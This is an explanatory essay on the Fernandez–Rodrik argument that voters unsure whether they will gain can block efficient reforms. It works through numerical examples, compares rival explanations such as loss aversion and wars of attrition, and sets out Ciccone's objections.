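# Why voters who do not know whether they will gain can block a reform: the Fernandez–Rodrik argument and its successors

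## Voting on a reform without knowing whether one will gain

The Fernandez–Rodrik argument in political economy explains how a majority of voters can reject a reform from which a majority would gain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) attributes the rejection to voters who cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain. These voters may be rational, comfortable with risk and well informed about the reform's effect on the country as a whole.

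Fernandez and Rodrik started by asking why tariff cuts are among the hardest measures for governments to pass, when economists agree on their benefits more widely than on almost anything else. Large liberalizations have almost always come with a change of regime or an economic crisis. Yet in several countries, including South Korea, Chile and Turkey, businesses that had opposed opening the economy became the policy's firmest defenders once it was in place. A theory of why people dislike free trade explains the opposition but makes the later support harder to understand. Fernandez and Rodrik proposed that the business owners had not known, before the reform, which of them would gain from it.

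In a simple example, a town of 100 voters must decide whether to build a new road. The road is the *reform*, and the existing streets, which the town keeps if the proposal fails, are the *status quo*. If the town builds the road, 60 residents will each gain $500 through shorter journeys or more passing customers, and 40 will each lose $400 through noise or lost customers. A resident's *type* is whether they would gain (a winner) or lose (a loser). *Ex ante* means before residents learn their types, and *ex post* means after, once the road has been open for a while.

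The road is an *efficient reform* because its total gains ($30,000) exceed its total losses ($16,000), even though it leaves 40 people worse off. Economists also use a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, under which nobody loses. The reforms that Fernandez and Rodrik study do not meet it. The road would meet it if the winners paid each loser $400, and the conflict would then disappear, but Fernandez and Rodrik assume that winners do not compensate losers.

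Under *majority rule*, each resident has one vote and the road needs more than half of the votes. How much each person stands to gain or lose does not affect the result. If each loser lost $800 instead of $400, total losses would come to $32,000 and the road would no longer be efficient, but a town in which everyone knew their type would still approve it by 60 to 40. Fernandez and Rodrik use majority voting mainly to make the argument concrete. The argument requires only that a reform is more likely to pass the more people favor it, and that people who feel strongly cannot turn the strength of their feeling into influence without giving something up.

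A resident may know that 60 of the 100 voters will win but have no reason to think she is likelier than anyone else to be one of them. The *expected value* of the road to her is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $400 = $140. A *risk-neutral* voter values the gamble at that amount, so she votes for the road. A risk-averse voter would value it at less than $140 and might vote against it. Fernandez and Rodrik assume risk neutrality, which makes their task harder because they can't use risk aversion to explain why voters reject a reform.

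### Who is uncertain, and about what

The resident in that calculation knows how many people will win and how large the gains and losses will be, but not whether she will be one of the winners. This is *individual-specific uncertainty*. *Aggregate uncertainty* is doubt about the totals. For example, the engineers may not know whether the road will help 60 residents or 20, or whether the gain will be $500 or $50.

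Real proposals usually involve uncertainty both about whether the reform will work and about who will gain. Fernandez and Rodrik's 1991 model leaves out the first kind, aggregate uncertainty. This omission changes what a rejection means. When voters doubt that a reform will work, they may be right to reject it, so a failed vote doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In the model, voters have no such doubt, because everyone knows that the reform is efficient and how many people it will benefit.

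Individual-specific uncertainty can also fall on voters equally or unequally, and most of the argument depends on this difference. Suppose first that nobody in town knows their type. All 100 residents then face the same 60% chance and the same expected gain of $140, so they all vote the same way. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) uses a similar situation as its benchmark. When voters start out alike and all know that nobody has learned anything more, the vote selects the policy with the higher expected value.

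Suppose instead that 30 of the residents own shops beside the planned junction and are sure to gain. They are *known winners*. The remaining 70 are *uncertain voters*, who can work out their odds. Since 30 of the 60 winners are known, the 70 must include 30 winners and 40 losers. An uncertain voter's chance of winning has dropped from 60% to about 43%, although the road will help and hurt exactly the same people. Fernandez and Rodrik's result depends on a drop of this kind. Known losers would move the odds the other way. If 30 householders along the route were sure to lose, each of the other 70 residents would have a chance of about 86%.

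In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, everyone knows which voters face more uncertainty than others. Anyone in the town can walk past the junction and see whose shops are there. Ali and colleagues therefore describe the 1991 model as one without asymmetric information, meaning that no voter has private knowledge that the others must guess. An uncertain voter only has to work out her own odds.

### Other explanations of blocked reform

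Many efficient reforms fail for reasons unrelated to voters' uncertainty about whether they will gain. Fernandez and Rodrik (1990), in *Why Is Trade Reform So Unpopular?*, an earlier version of the paper, called their argument "complementary to the usual explanations", and several causes may well work against the same proposal. But the other explanations rely on assumptions that theirs does not need, and they lead to different predictions about what happens once a reform is in place.

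#### Attachment to the status quo

Psychologists and economists use "status quo bias" to mean an individual's tendency to stick with an option because it is the existing one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions and varied the wording. Some students read that they had inherited a sum of money and had to choose among several investments. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio with a large holding in one of those investments, and that they could keep or change the portfolio at negligible cost. Pooling all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option drew about 17 percentage points more support as the status quo than as an alternative.

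The students had no money at stake, and only 31 of 54 comparisons passed even a lenient statistical test. Real choices were also consistent with the bias, though. Among Harvard employees who enrolled in a health plan for the first time in 1986, 9.8% picked the long-standing Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, compared with 31% of those who had enrolled earlier. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions with about 600 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in three of the questions, but not in the one about car color.

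A town of such people would reject many roads because each of them would favor the existing streets before weighing the gains and losses. The voters in the 1991 model have no such preference. They would make the same choice between having the road and not having it if the road already existed and the proposal were to tear it up, provided that they knew no more about their own gains and losses. The bias that Fernandez and Rodrik describe appears only in the outcome of the vote and cannot be found by examining any single voter.

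Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, is the closest psychological rival to the Fernandez–Rodrik argument because it can produce the same reversal of opinion. Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, built it into a model of majority voting. In their model, people measure gains and losses from the policy in force, so they resist a change and then, once it is established, resist its removal. Their example is the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the American health insurance law. Many polls found more opponents than supporters when Congress passed it in 2010, but by January 2017 a majority favored it for the first time.

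Those polls do not show which account is right, because Americans were also learning during those years what the law did for them. The two accounts make different predictions about people who knew from the start how a reform would affect them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's theory, these people have no reason to change sides, because they have nothing to learn. If they are loss-averse, they may change sides anyway, because once the reform is in place it is something they could lose.

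Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi (2026) build on the reluctance to switch in *Why Efficient Reforms Fail*. In their model, players lose some payoff by leaving the default action and choose with some random error, so an inferior arrangement can survive even when everyone would do better under another. They also show that under a unanimity rule, one sufficiently spiteful player can block a reform that benefits everybody, including that player. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument needs neither error nor spite. Their model includes a cost of moving between industries, but this is an ordinary expense of retraining or retooling, whereas the loss in the 2026 model comes from leaving the default itself. A worker pays part of the moving cost up front, and only then learns how large the rest would be and so whether the move is worthwhile.

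Fernandez and Rodrik also set aside a bias that the economist Anne Krueger had described, in which the public may feel more sympathy for losers it can identify than for the same number who are only a statistic. In the 1991 model, each voter considers only their own expected gain.

#### Well-organized special interests

Suppose that one of the town's losers owns a toll bridge and would lose $10,000 instead of $400. The road is still efficient, with total losses of $25,600 against gains of $30,000. The bridge owner has a strong reason to pay for a campaign against it. The 60 winners have more at stake in total, but each would gain only $500 and could use the road without contributing to the campaign for it. Olson (1965) focused on this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that a shared interest does not by itself lead people to act on it, and that small groups behave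 differently from large ones. Large groups can still lobby. According to a summary of Olson's account by Econlib, an online economics library, they do so by selling their members something else and using the proceeds to pay for the lobbying.

This explanation requires some people to have more influence than their votes give them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, every vote counts equally and nobody lobbies. Lobbying alone also does little to explain the puzzle about trade, because business was the organized group in those countries and had opposed a policy that it later defended. We would still need to explain why a group able to pursue its interests misjudged them, or seemed to.

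#### A median voter who knows they will lose

If voters are ranked from the largest loss to the largest gain, the one in the middle is the median voter. Under majority rule the median voter is on the winning side, so a reform fails if that voter would lose from it. Suppose the road would cost 55 residents $100 each and bring the other 45 a gain of $1,000 each. It would be very efficient, with $45,000 of gains against $5,500 of losses, but it would be defeated by 55 votes to 45.

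Everyone here knows whether they will gain or lose, and the majority votes against the road because it would make them worse off. Fernandez and Rodrik's puzzle is why voters reject reforms from which most people would gain. If someone imposed the road on the town despite the vote, the 55 losers would still be worse off and would vote to close it, whereas in the 1991 model a majority would want to keep the reform.

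#### Groups that wait for each other to give in

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, published in the same journal issue as Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, Alesina and Drazen (1991) used a war of attrition to explain why countries put up for years with deficits and inflation that everyone agrees must end. Ending the deficit means higher taxes, and the group that gives in first bears the larger share of them. Until one gives in, inflation and stopgap finance hurt both groups. Each group knows how much the delay hurts it, but knows only the range of its rival's possible losses and how likely each is. So it holds out until the harm from waiting a moment longer equals the expected benefit, which is the chance that the rival gives in at that moment multiplied by what the group would gain if the rival did.

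France in the 1920s is one of their main examples. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. The Conservatives, who wanted higher indirect taxes, and the Socialists, who wanted a levy on capital, both opposed it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and capital left the country. The stabilization that succeeded in 1926 closely resembled a program from 1924.

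Uncertainty also drives this model, so it is easy to confuse with Fernandez and Rodrik's, but here each group is uncertain about its rival. Each of Alesina and Drazen's groups knows what it loses from delay and what it would lose by conceding, and it has information that its rival lacks. The groups agree that the change must come eventually, but they can hold it up until one of them gives way. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters do not know how the reform would affect them. They hide nothing from one another and can hold up the reform only by outvoting the other side.

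## The static argument: how uncertain voters block a reform most would come to support

In the town where 30 shopkeepers know they will gain from the road, the other 70 residents have enough votes to stop it. Those 70 include 30 winners, who would gain a total of $15,000, and 40 losers, who would lose $16,000. Each of the 70 therefore expects to lose about $14 and votes no. The road fails 70 to 30, although 60 residents would have gained from it and the town as a whole would have been $14,000 better off.

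The same road would have passed unanimously if nobody had known whether they would gain or lose, but a small increase in the number of known winners can reverse the result. With 27 known winners, each of the other 73 residents would expect to gain about $7, and the road would pass unanimously. With 29, each of the other 71 would expect to lose about $7, and the road would fail by 71 votes to 29. It would keep failing until there were 51 known winners, who could pass it by themselves.

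### The two examples of 1991

Fernandez and Rodrik made the argument with two numerical examples that use shares of the electorate. Their economy has a winning sector, where the reform raises incomes, and a losing sector, where it lowers them. Everyone already in the winning sector gains. Some people in the losing sector also gain, because the reform draws them into the winning sector, but nobody in the losing sector can tell beforehand who they will be.

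In the first example, 40% of voters work in the winning sector and 60% in the losing sector. One third of those in the losing sector, or 20% of all voters, will also gain from the reform. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. With 60% of voters winning and 40% losing, the average gain per voter is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the reform is efficient. If all voters knew in advance whether they would win or lose, it would pass by 60% to 40%.

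A voter in the losing sector knows only that she has one chance in three of winning. Her expected value is 1/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.2 = −0.067. Everybody in the sector makes the same calculation and votes against the reform, which fails by 60% to 40%. Those voting against it include the 20% of voters who would have moved and gained. Had they known, they would have supported it, but before the vote they cannot tell whether they are in that group or among the 40% who would have lost.

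Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the reform fails even if all the voters know that a majority would support it afterwards, and know that everyone else knows it too. Telling people that most of them will benefit would therefore change no votes. A voter in the losing sector would change her vote only if she learned something about her own prospects.

Ali and colleagues remark that in the 1991 model "the ex ante optimal policy always wins." This is true if "optimal" means preferred by a majority on the day of the vote, since most voters in the example expect the reform to leave them worse off and so reject it. But if "optimal" means having the larger total gain, the majority chooses the wrong policy.

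A reform can fail even when its total gain is very large. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, described an electorate of 100 in which a reform would bring 51 people five zlotys each and cost the other 49 one zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. Forty-nine of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters do not know which two of them will also win, so each expects to lose 0.76 zloty. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although its gains are more than five times its losses.

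In the 1991 paper's second example, uncertainty instead leads voters to pass a reform they would reject if they knew who would gain. Only 10% of voters work in the winning sector, and only 30% of all voters will gain from the reform. Those who gain receive 0.3 each, while the other 70% lose 0.067 each. If everyone knew whether they would gain, the reform would fail by 70% to 30%. But a voter in the losing sector has a two-in-nine chance of gaining 0.3, so her expected gain is about 0.015. Everyone therefore votes yes, and 70% of them end up worse off.

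This reform is efficient too, with a total effect of about +0.043 per voter. Here uncertainty leads voters to pass a reform that a fully informed majority would have rejected. The two examples show only that uncertainty can change the result of a single vote in either direction. Fernandez and Rodrik's claim that uncertainty favors the status quo depends on what happens when people can vote again.

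### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises: majority rule, risk neutrality, a known number of winners, uncertainty about who they are, and no costless transfers. If we drop some of these, the reform in the first example passes. Dropping others doesn't change the vote, but it changes what we can conclude from it.

Majority rule can block the reform because it gives every vote the same weight, however much the voter stands to gain or lose. In the first example, the winning sector stands to gain 0.08 in total (0.4 × 0.2), and the losing sector expects to lose 0.04 (0.6 × 0.067). If influence were proportional to stakes, the supporters would outweigh the opponents by two to one. Fernandez and Rodrik note that lobbying without cost or friction would have this effect and would lead to the adoption of every efficient reform. A similar result to theirs could arise without democracy,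 however, if the government followed the wishes of the middle interest group instead of the middle voter.

The number of votes required also matters. If a reform needed only 40% of the vote, the winning sector in the first example could pass it alone. Under a unanimity rule, uncertainty could help a reform pass but could never defeat one that would pass if types were known, because a single known loser would be enough to block it. The reform in the second example would pass unanimously if voters were uncertain but fail if they knew their types.

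Rodrik observes that the reform is even less likely to pass if voters are risk averse rather than risk neutral. But the result would then no longer depend on some voters knowing that they will gain, because even a town where nobody knew their type could reject the road.

The argument assumes that everyone knows the number of winners, but the vote can come out the same without that assumption. Suppose voters in the losing sector think it equally likely that none of them will win and that two thirds of them will. Each still has one chance in three overall, so a risk-neutral voter still votes no. But we could no longer say that the vote had deprived a majority of a gain. If two thirds of the losing sector would have won, 80% of all voters have missed out. If none would have, the reform would have reduced total income and hurt 60% of voters, so they were right to reject it.

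If everyone knew who the winners were, the reform would pass by 60% to 40%. Partial information could also be enough to pass it. Suppose people in the losing sector learned that all the future winners among them were under 40, and that half the sector was under 40. The younger half would then have a two-in-three chance of winning and would each expect to gain 0.067. They would vote with the winning sector and pass the reform with 70% of the vote, even though a third of these younger voters would turn out to be losers. The result therefore depends on there being enough uncertain voters and on their having similar odds.

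Finally, Fernandez and Rodrik assume that the winners cannot pay for votes without costs beyond the payments themselves. If they could, people in the winning sector could give everyone in the losing sector 0.07 before the vote. This would cost about half of what they stood to gain and make the reform worthwhile for every voter.

### Which efficient reforms uncertain voters block

Fernandez and Rodrik's set-up implies a general condition for this kind of failure, though they do not give one. Let *w* be the share of voters who are known winners, and let *p* be the probability that each remaining voter wins. A winner gains *g* and a loser loses *l*. The condition is easiest to state using the *polarization ratio*, *l/g*, which is 400/500, or 0.8, for the town's road.

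An uncertain voter expects to gain *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. She votes no if this is negative, which means that

*l/g* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the number of winners per loser among the uncertain voters. In the town with 30 known winners, it is 30/40, or 0.75. The road's ratio of 0.8 is just above that, so the uncertain residents vote against the road.

For the reform to be efficient, the gains of all the winners, known and unknown, must exceed the losses. The winners make up a share *w* + (1 − *w*)*p* of the electorate and the losers a share (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*), so the reform is efficient if

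*l/g* < [*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*] / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)].

This right-hand side is the number of winners per loser in the whole electorate. In the town it is 60/40, or 1.5.

Uncertain voters therefore block an efficient reform when the known winners are less than half of the electorate and the polarization ratio lies between these two limits:

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *l/g* < [*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*] / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)].

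For most voters to gain ex post, *w* + (1 − *w*)*p* must also be more than 1/2, which is true exactly when the upper limit is more than 1. In the first 1991 example, *w* is 0.4 and *p* is 1/3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5. The actual ratio is 1, halfway between them.

| Example | Known winners | An uncertain voter's chance of winning | Polarization ratio | Efficient reforms fail between | Vote |
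|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town road, 30 known winners | 30% | 43% | 0.8 | 0.75 and 1.5 | Fails |
| First 1991 example | 40% | 33% | 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Fails |
| Rodrik's zlotys | 49% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.04 and 1.04 | Fails |
| Second 1991 example | 10% | 22% | 0.22 | 0.29 and 0.43 | Passes |

The distance between the two limits is *w* / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)]. This distance is zero when *w* is zero, so if there are no known winners, risk-neutral voters would not block any efficient reform.

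When all voters face the same odds, each one's expected gain is the total gain divided by the number of voters, so self-interested voters support exactly those reforms that increase the total. Once some people know that they will win, the others can no longer count those people's gains in their own expected gain. The uncertain voters decide based on what is left, which can be negative even when the total is positive. In the first example, the total of +0.04 consists of +0.08 for the winning sector and −0.04 for the losing sector, which has the majority.

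Ciccone (2004), in a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, also noted that when all voters know only the overall distribution of gains and losses, reforms pass if and only if their total effect is positive. A 2001 draft of the comment gave an example with no known winners, in which voters could reconsider the policy in a second period. In that example, uncertainty stopped only policies that reduced total income. Ciccone called this the main difference from a two-period version of the 1991 example, where uncertainty can also stop policies that raise total income.

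So risk-neutral voters will reject an efficient reform only if some of them are more uncertain than others about whether they will gain. We can see the effect of this difference by keeping the reform in the first example fixed, with 60% of voters winning and 40% losing, and varying only how many of the winners know in advance that they will win. The upper limit stays at 1.5 throughout.

| Known winners (share of all voters) | Lower limit | Efficient reforms fail if a loser's loss, as a multiple of a winner's gain, is between |
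|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | No such range |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 49% | 0.275 | 0.275 and 1.5 |

The range is widest when the known winners are just short of a majority. Once they have a majority, they can pass the reform without anyone else's support. Rodrik's example is so lopsided because its 49 known winners are two votes short of one.

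Known losers, by contrast, improve the uncertain voters' odds. If there are known losers but no known winners, and the uncertain voters still expect to lose, the reform's total effect must be negative and they are right to reject it. When there are both known winners and known losers, uncertain voters can block an efficient reform only if the known winners gain more than the known losers lose. The argument therefore applies only to reforms whose clearest effects beforehand are benefits. It covers a tariff cut if exporters know they will gain and other businesses are unsure, but not the closure of a named factory that produces scattered savings nobody can foresee.

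Uncertain voters reject some efficient reforms, but they can also block inefficient ones. As long as the only people who know their type are winners, and they are a minority, the others will never pass an inefficient reform. If the uncertain voters expect to gain, then every voter does, so the total effect must be positive. An informed majority can pass an inefficient reform because winners may ignore losses that fall on others. If losers in the first example lost 0.4 each instead of 0.2, the total effect would be −0.04, yet voters who knew their types would still pass the reform by 60% to 40%. Uncertain voters would reject it.

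### The trade model

Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledged that their examples might look contrived, since they don't show why everyone doesn't move to the sector where people do so much better after the reform, or why people can't tell in advance whether they will gain. They explained both with a model of trade in which moving between sectors is costly and nobody knows beforehand exactly how costly it will be for them.

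In the model, a small country produces two goods, X and Y, using only labor. A tariff protects the producers of Y from imports. At first, the tariff is just high enough for workers to earn the same wage in both sectors. Cutting it makes X more valuable relative to Y. Measured in units of Y, the wage in sector Y stays the same and the wage in sector X rises. But workers in sector Y also buy some X, which is now more expensive relative to their wage, so those who stay in the sector are worse off.

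Workers can move to sector X, but they face two costs. The first is a common cost of preparing to move, which is the same for everyone. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest this could be the cost of learning the skills sector X needs. The second is a personal cost, which depends on the worker's abilities. A worker discovers her personal cost only after paying the common cost, and she pays it only if she moves. The same set-up can describe a factory owner who has to spend money investigating a new industry before finding out how cheaply the firm could produce there.

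Once a worker has paid the common cost, she can't get it back, so she ignores it when deciding whether to move. She moves if the wage gap between the sectors is larger than her personal cost. Before that, she has to decide whether to prepare at all. She prepares if her chance of moving, multiplied by the average amount she would gain by moving, is at least as large as the common cost. If personal costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum *C*, this condition becomes

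(wage gap)² / 2*C* ≥ common cost.

Workers mind uncertainty less because they can stay put. A worker whose personal cost of moving turns out to be low switches sectors, while one whose cost is high stays in sector Y and loses only the cost of preparing. Ciccone describes these workers as "effectively risk-loving," because a wider spread of possible costs can raise the value of the gamble. They may still vote against the reform.

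Fernandez and Rodrik consider a tariff cut that brings the wage gap to the point where a worker in sector Y expects to do equally well by preparing or by staying where she is. If she stays, her wage buys as much Y as before but less X, so her expected real income is lower than under the status quo whichever she chooses. Every worker in sector Y therefore votes against the cut, and the tariff stays if sector Y has more than half of the workers.

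If workers know their personal costs when they vote, those with very low costs may see that they would gain even after paying to move. Fernandez and Rodrik show that this is possible when the wage in sector Y is 1, the highest personal cost is 2, and workers spend half their income on X. They do not specify the common cost, but a value of 0.25 keeps the arithmetic simple.

With these numbers, preparing is just worthwhile when the wage gap is 1, because 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The reform therefore raises the wage in sector X from 1 to 2, and the price of X relative to Y doubles. Since X accounts for half of spending, the cost of living, measured in units of Y, rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. A worker therefore needs an income of about 1.41 to be as well off as before.

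A worker who does not know her personal cost has an even chance of finding that it is below 1 and moving. Movers pay 0.5 on average, so they keep 1.5 of their new wage of 2. Workers who stay earn 1. After subtracting the common cost of 0.25, she expects an income of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 = 1. She needs 1.41 to keep her real income unchanged, so she expects it to fall by about 29%.

After moving, a worker would have 2 − 0.25 minus her personal cost. If she knows that cost, she can compare this amount with 1.41, and she gains from the reform if her cost is less than about 0.34. Since personal costs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, about 17% of the workers in sector Y would favor the reform if they knew their costs, but none favor it when they are uncertain.

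About another 21% of workers, with personal costs between 0.34 and 0.75, would move to sector X if the reform passed but would still vote against it. Moving is their best response to a reform they would rather avoid. They matter later, in Ciccone's objection, because once they have moved they have a reason to keep the reform.

Whether the 17% are enough to change the result depends on the relative size of the two sectors. Everyone in sector X supports the reform. If sector Y, the losing sector, has 55% of the workers, the reform gets 45% of the vote when workers don't know their types and about 54% when they do. Uncertainty changes the result only when sector Y has between 50% and about 60% of the workers. Below that range the reform passes in both cases, and above it the reform fails in both.

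These parameters have a problem that Fernandez and Rodrik do not mention. When half of all spending goes on X, sector Y cannot both employ a majority of the workers and compete with imports. Wages are equal before the reform, so sector Y, with 55% of the workers, produces 55% of the country's output by value. But people spend only half of their income on Y, so the country would produce more Y than it consumed. It would have no reason to import Y, and there would be no imports for the tariff to keep out.

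A lower share of spending on X solves the problem. If workers spend 30% of their income on X and everything else stays the same, doubling the price of X raises the cost of living by only about 23%. About 26% of the workers in sector Y would support the reform if they knew their personal costs, and still none would if they did not. Uncertainty would change the result whenever sector Y had between 50% and about 67% of the workers, and the country would import Y throughout that range.

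In this version the reform is also efficient. If 55% of workers are in sector Y and the reform abolishes the tariff, total real income rises by about 6% after subtracting the costs of preparing and moving. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that workers in sector X receive all the tariff revenue. These workers lose that income under the reform, but their higher wages more than make up for it, so they still vote for the reform.

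The share of spending on X has a large effect because it determines how much the reform hurts people who stay in sector Y. If workers bought only X, nobody in sector Y could gain, even with full information. The higher wage in sector X would buy exactly as much X as the old wage did, and anyone who moved would also have paid the cost of moving.

A much larger tariff cut can win the uncertain workers over. It widens the wage gap, which makes a worker more likely to move and increases what she gains if she does. In the version with 30% of spending on X, workers in sector Y would all vote no until the price of X had risen to about two and a half times its original level. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest that a reform may need to be large before people respond as its designers hope, but a government can't cut a tariff by more than its full amount. They add that the advice may fail if voters are risk-averse,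 because a larger reform is also a larger gamble and could strengthen their preference for the status quo.

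## From a single vote to a lasting bias, and Ciccone's objection

In a single vote under uncertainty, people can mistakenly reject a reform or mistakenly pass one, so Fernandez and Rodrik rested their claim of a status quo bias on what happens when people vote again. Later votes can correct only the second mistake, because voters find out who gains and who loses only if the reform passes. If the town builds the road, a year later all the residents know whether they have gained or lost, and a majority that has lost can vote to close it. If the town rejects the road, the 70 uncertain residents learn nothing, face the same odds the next year and vote no again.

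A second vote in each of the two 1991 examples shows the effect. The first reform, from which 60% of voters would gain, fails by 60% to 40% both times. The second reform passes unanimously, and then the 70% who have lost from it repeal it. After the second vote, neither reform is in force. If people had known their types from the start, only the first reform would be in force, so the only lasting effect of uncertainty is to block that reform.

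### The four possible histories

Fernandez and Rodrik added a second period to their trade model. At the start of each period, voters decide whether the tariff cut will apply during that period, so four policy histories are possible. Workers then decide whether to prepare for a move and whether to go through with it, and they earn the wage of the sector they end up in. If voters repeal the cut, prices return to their original level.

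| First vote | Second vote | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Workers learn their types, and a majority wants to keep the reform |
| Yes | No | Workers learn their types, and a majority repeals the reform |
| No | No | Nobody learns anything, and the reform fails again |
| No | Yes | Cannot happen if the periods are equally long |

The last history is impossible because voters who have rejected a reform know no more at the second vote than they did at the first, so if they would accept it at the second, they would have accepted it at the first. Moving costs strengthen this argument because, as Ciccone noted, a worker pays to move only once, so a reform that is worthwhile for one period of higher wages is even more worthwhile for two.

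A long second period would change this. In the second 1991 example, an uncertain voter expects to gain about 0.015 from each year of the reform. Suppose the first period lasts one year and the second three. If voters pass the reform immediately, the losers will discover who they are and repeal it after a year. If voters wait until the second vote to pass it, it will run for three years before anyone can repeal it, and each uncertain voter expects to gain three times as much. Known winners also prefer three years to one. Everyone therefore votes no the first time and yes the second. Fernandez and Rodrik considered periods of unequal length artificial and left them out.

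A reform can also be introduced without a first vote and then win a later one. In South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments imposed the trade reforms, and business owners then learned whether they gained or lost, as they would have after a vote.

### When voters expect repeal

The prospect of a second vote can also cause a reform to lose the first. Suppose that 100 workers vote each year on a tariff cut. Ten of them already work in the export industry and will gain. Each of the other 90 can pay a one-time fee of $40 for a course that shows whether she is suited to that industry. Thirty are suited to it and will gain $150 a year after moving there. The other 60 are not, and higher prices will cost them $30 a year.

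Before paying for the $40 course, each of the 90 workers can expect to gain (30 × $150 − 60 × $30) / 90 = $30 a year from the cut. If the cut were certain to last two years, each would expect to gain $60 for her $40, and everyone would vote for it. But after one year the 60 losers will know who they are and will have enough votes to repeal it. The 90 workers can foresee this, so they expect only $30 for their $40 and vote no.

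The losers' power to repeal the reform therefore prevents anyone from trying it. With a binding promise to keep the cut for two years, the reform would pass unanimously, although 60 people would come to regret their votes. Voting every two years instead of every year would have the same effect. Fernandez and Rodrik observed more generally that the possibility of repeal deters voters less when votes are further apart. It also deters them less when they care little about the future, because a reform they would accept as permanent must then bring most of its benefit early.

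### When everyone is equally uncertain

Ciccone questioned Fernandez and Rodrik's conclusion from the second vote. Their conclusion requires that a reform have no more support after people have tried it than it would have had at the outset if they had known their types. When this condition holds, the second vote removes every reform that informed voters would have rejected. Ciccone showed that it does not always hold, even in the 1991 trade model, and that when it does, the reforms that uncertainty blocks may deserve to fail.

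The second point is easiest to see in a town where nobody knows their type, as in the two-period example from Ciccone's 2001 draft. The table below illustrates the four cases in that example with numbers for a town of 100 voters. The amounts are per year that the road is open, and opening or closing it costs nothing.

| Winners and losers | Average effect per resident | Votes if everyone knows their type | Votes if nobody knows their type |
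|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain $500, 40 lose $400 | +$140 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 60 gain $500, 40 lose $1,000 | −$100 | Yes, yes | No, no |
| 40 gain $500, 60 lose $200 | +$80 | No, no | Yes, no |
| 40 gain $500, 60 lose $400 | −$40 | No, no | No, no |

The second row is the only one in which uncertainty changes whether the town has the road after the second vote. Informed residents would build that road and keep it, because the 60 winners outvote the 40 losers even though the losses exceed the gains. Uncertain residents reject it, which leaves the town $10,000 a year better off. In the third row, uncertainty gives the town one year of an efficient road that informed residents would never have built.

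So fewer roads survive when residents are uncertain, but all the roads lost would have made the town poorer. In the draft, Ciccone objected to calling this a bias against reform, citing a dictionary that defines reform as a change for the better.

When some voters know they will win, uncertainty blocks both efficient and inefficient reforms, so the harm it does depends on which reforms people propose. In the first 1991 example, it blocks every reform with a polarization ratio above 0.5. Of these, only the ones below 1.5 are efficient. If the proposed reforms' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 2, uncertainty blocks two efficient reforms for every inefficient one. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 4, it blocks five inefficient reforms for every two efficient ones.

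### Workers who can stay where they are

Ciccone's main criticism concerns the trade model, where workers can respond to a reform by moving to another sector. Workers in the losing sector can stay where they are if moving proves expensive, so uncertainty about the cost of moving can raise their expected gain from the reform.

A numerical example shows how this can lead workers to approve a reform they would otherwise reject. Suppose a quarter of workers are in sector X, which gains from the tariff cut, and three quarters are in sector Y. Before the cut, everyone earns 100 a year. The cut doubles the wage in X to 200 and raises the cost of living by 15%, as it would if workers spent a fifth of their income on goods from X. Moving from Y to X has a one-time cost that varies by worker and is spread evenly between 0 and 550, with an average of 275. There is no separate cost of preparing, and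 workers give both years equal weight.

Someone who stays in sector Y earns 200 over two years but would need 230 to be as well off as without the reform. Someone with the average moving cost would do even worse by moving, with only 400 − 275 = 125 left. If everyone in sector Y had that cost, they would all stay and lose about 13% of their real income, so they would all vote no.

But the costs vary, and about 36% of the workers in sector Y will find that theirs is below 200. They will move, and on average they will have 100 more than if they had stayed. A worker who does not yet know her cost therefore expects to have about 200 + 0.36 × 100 = 236. This is more than the 230 she needs, so everyone in sector Y votes for the cut, provided they expect it to last both years.

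If workers know their costs when they vote, the cut fails. A worker in sector Y supports it only if her cost is below 170, since 400 − 170 = 230. About 31% of the sector, or 23% of all workers, have costs that low. With the 25% of workers in sector X, who also support the cut, they make up 48% of the vote.

Workers who do not know their own moving costs may also support a reform because the average cost is lower than the typical worker's. Moving may be very cheap for a few workers and slightly too expensive for most, so everyone can hope to be among the few. Ciccone considered this more realistic than the argument from the option to stay. The second 1991 example works the same way, so Fernandez and Rodrik had already allowed for this possibility. They expected the second vote to reverse the result.

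### Workers who adapt and then defend the reform

In the numerical version above, the second vote does not reverse the result. Once the cut is in force, every worker in sector Y whose cost is below 200 moves. These movers make up 27% of all workers, so sector X now has 52% of the electorate. The movers have already paid their costs and cannot recover them. In the second year they will earn 200 if the reform stays and 100 if it is repealed, and repeal would lower prices by only about 13%. They vote to keep the reform, and it survives by 52% to 48%.

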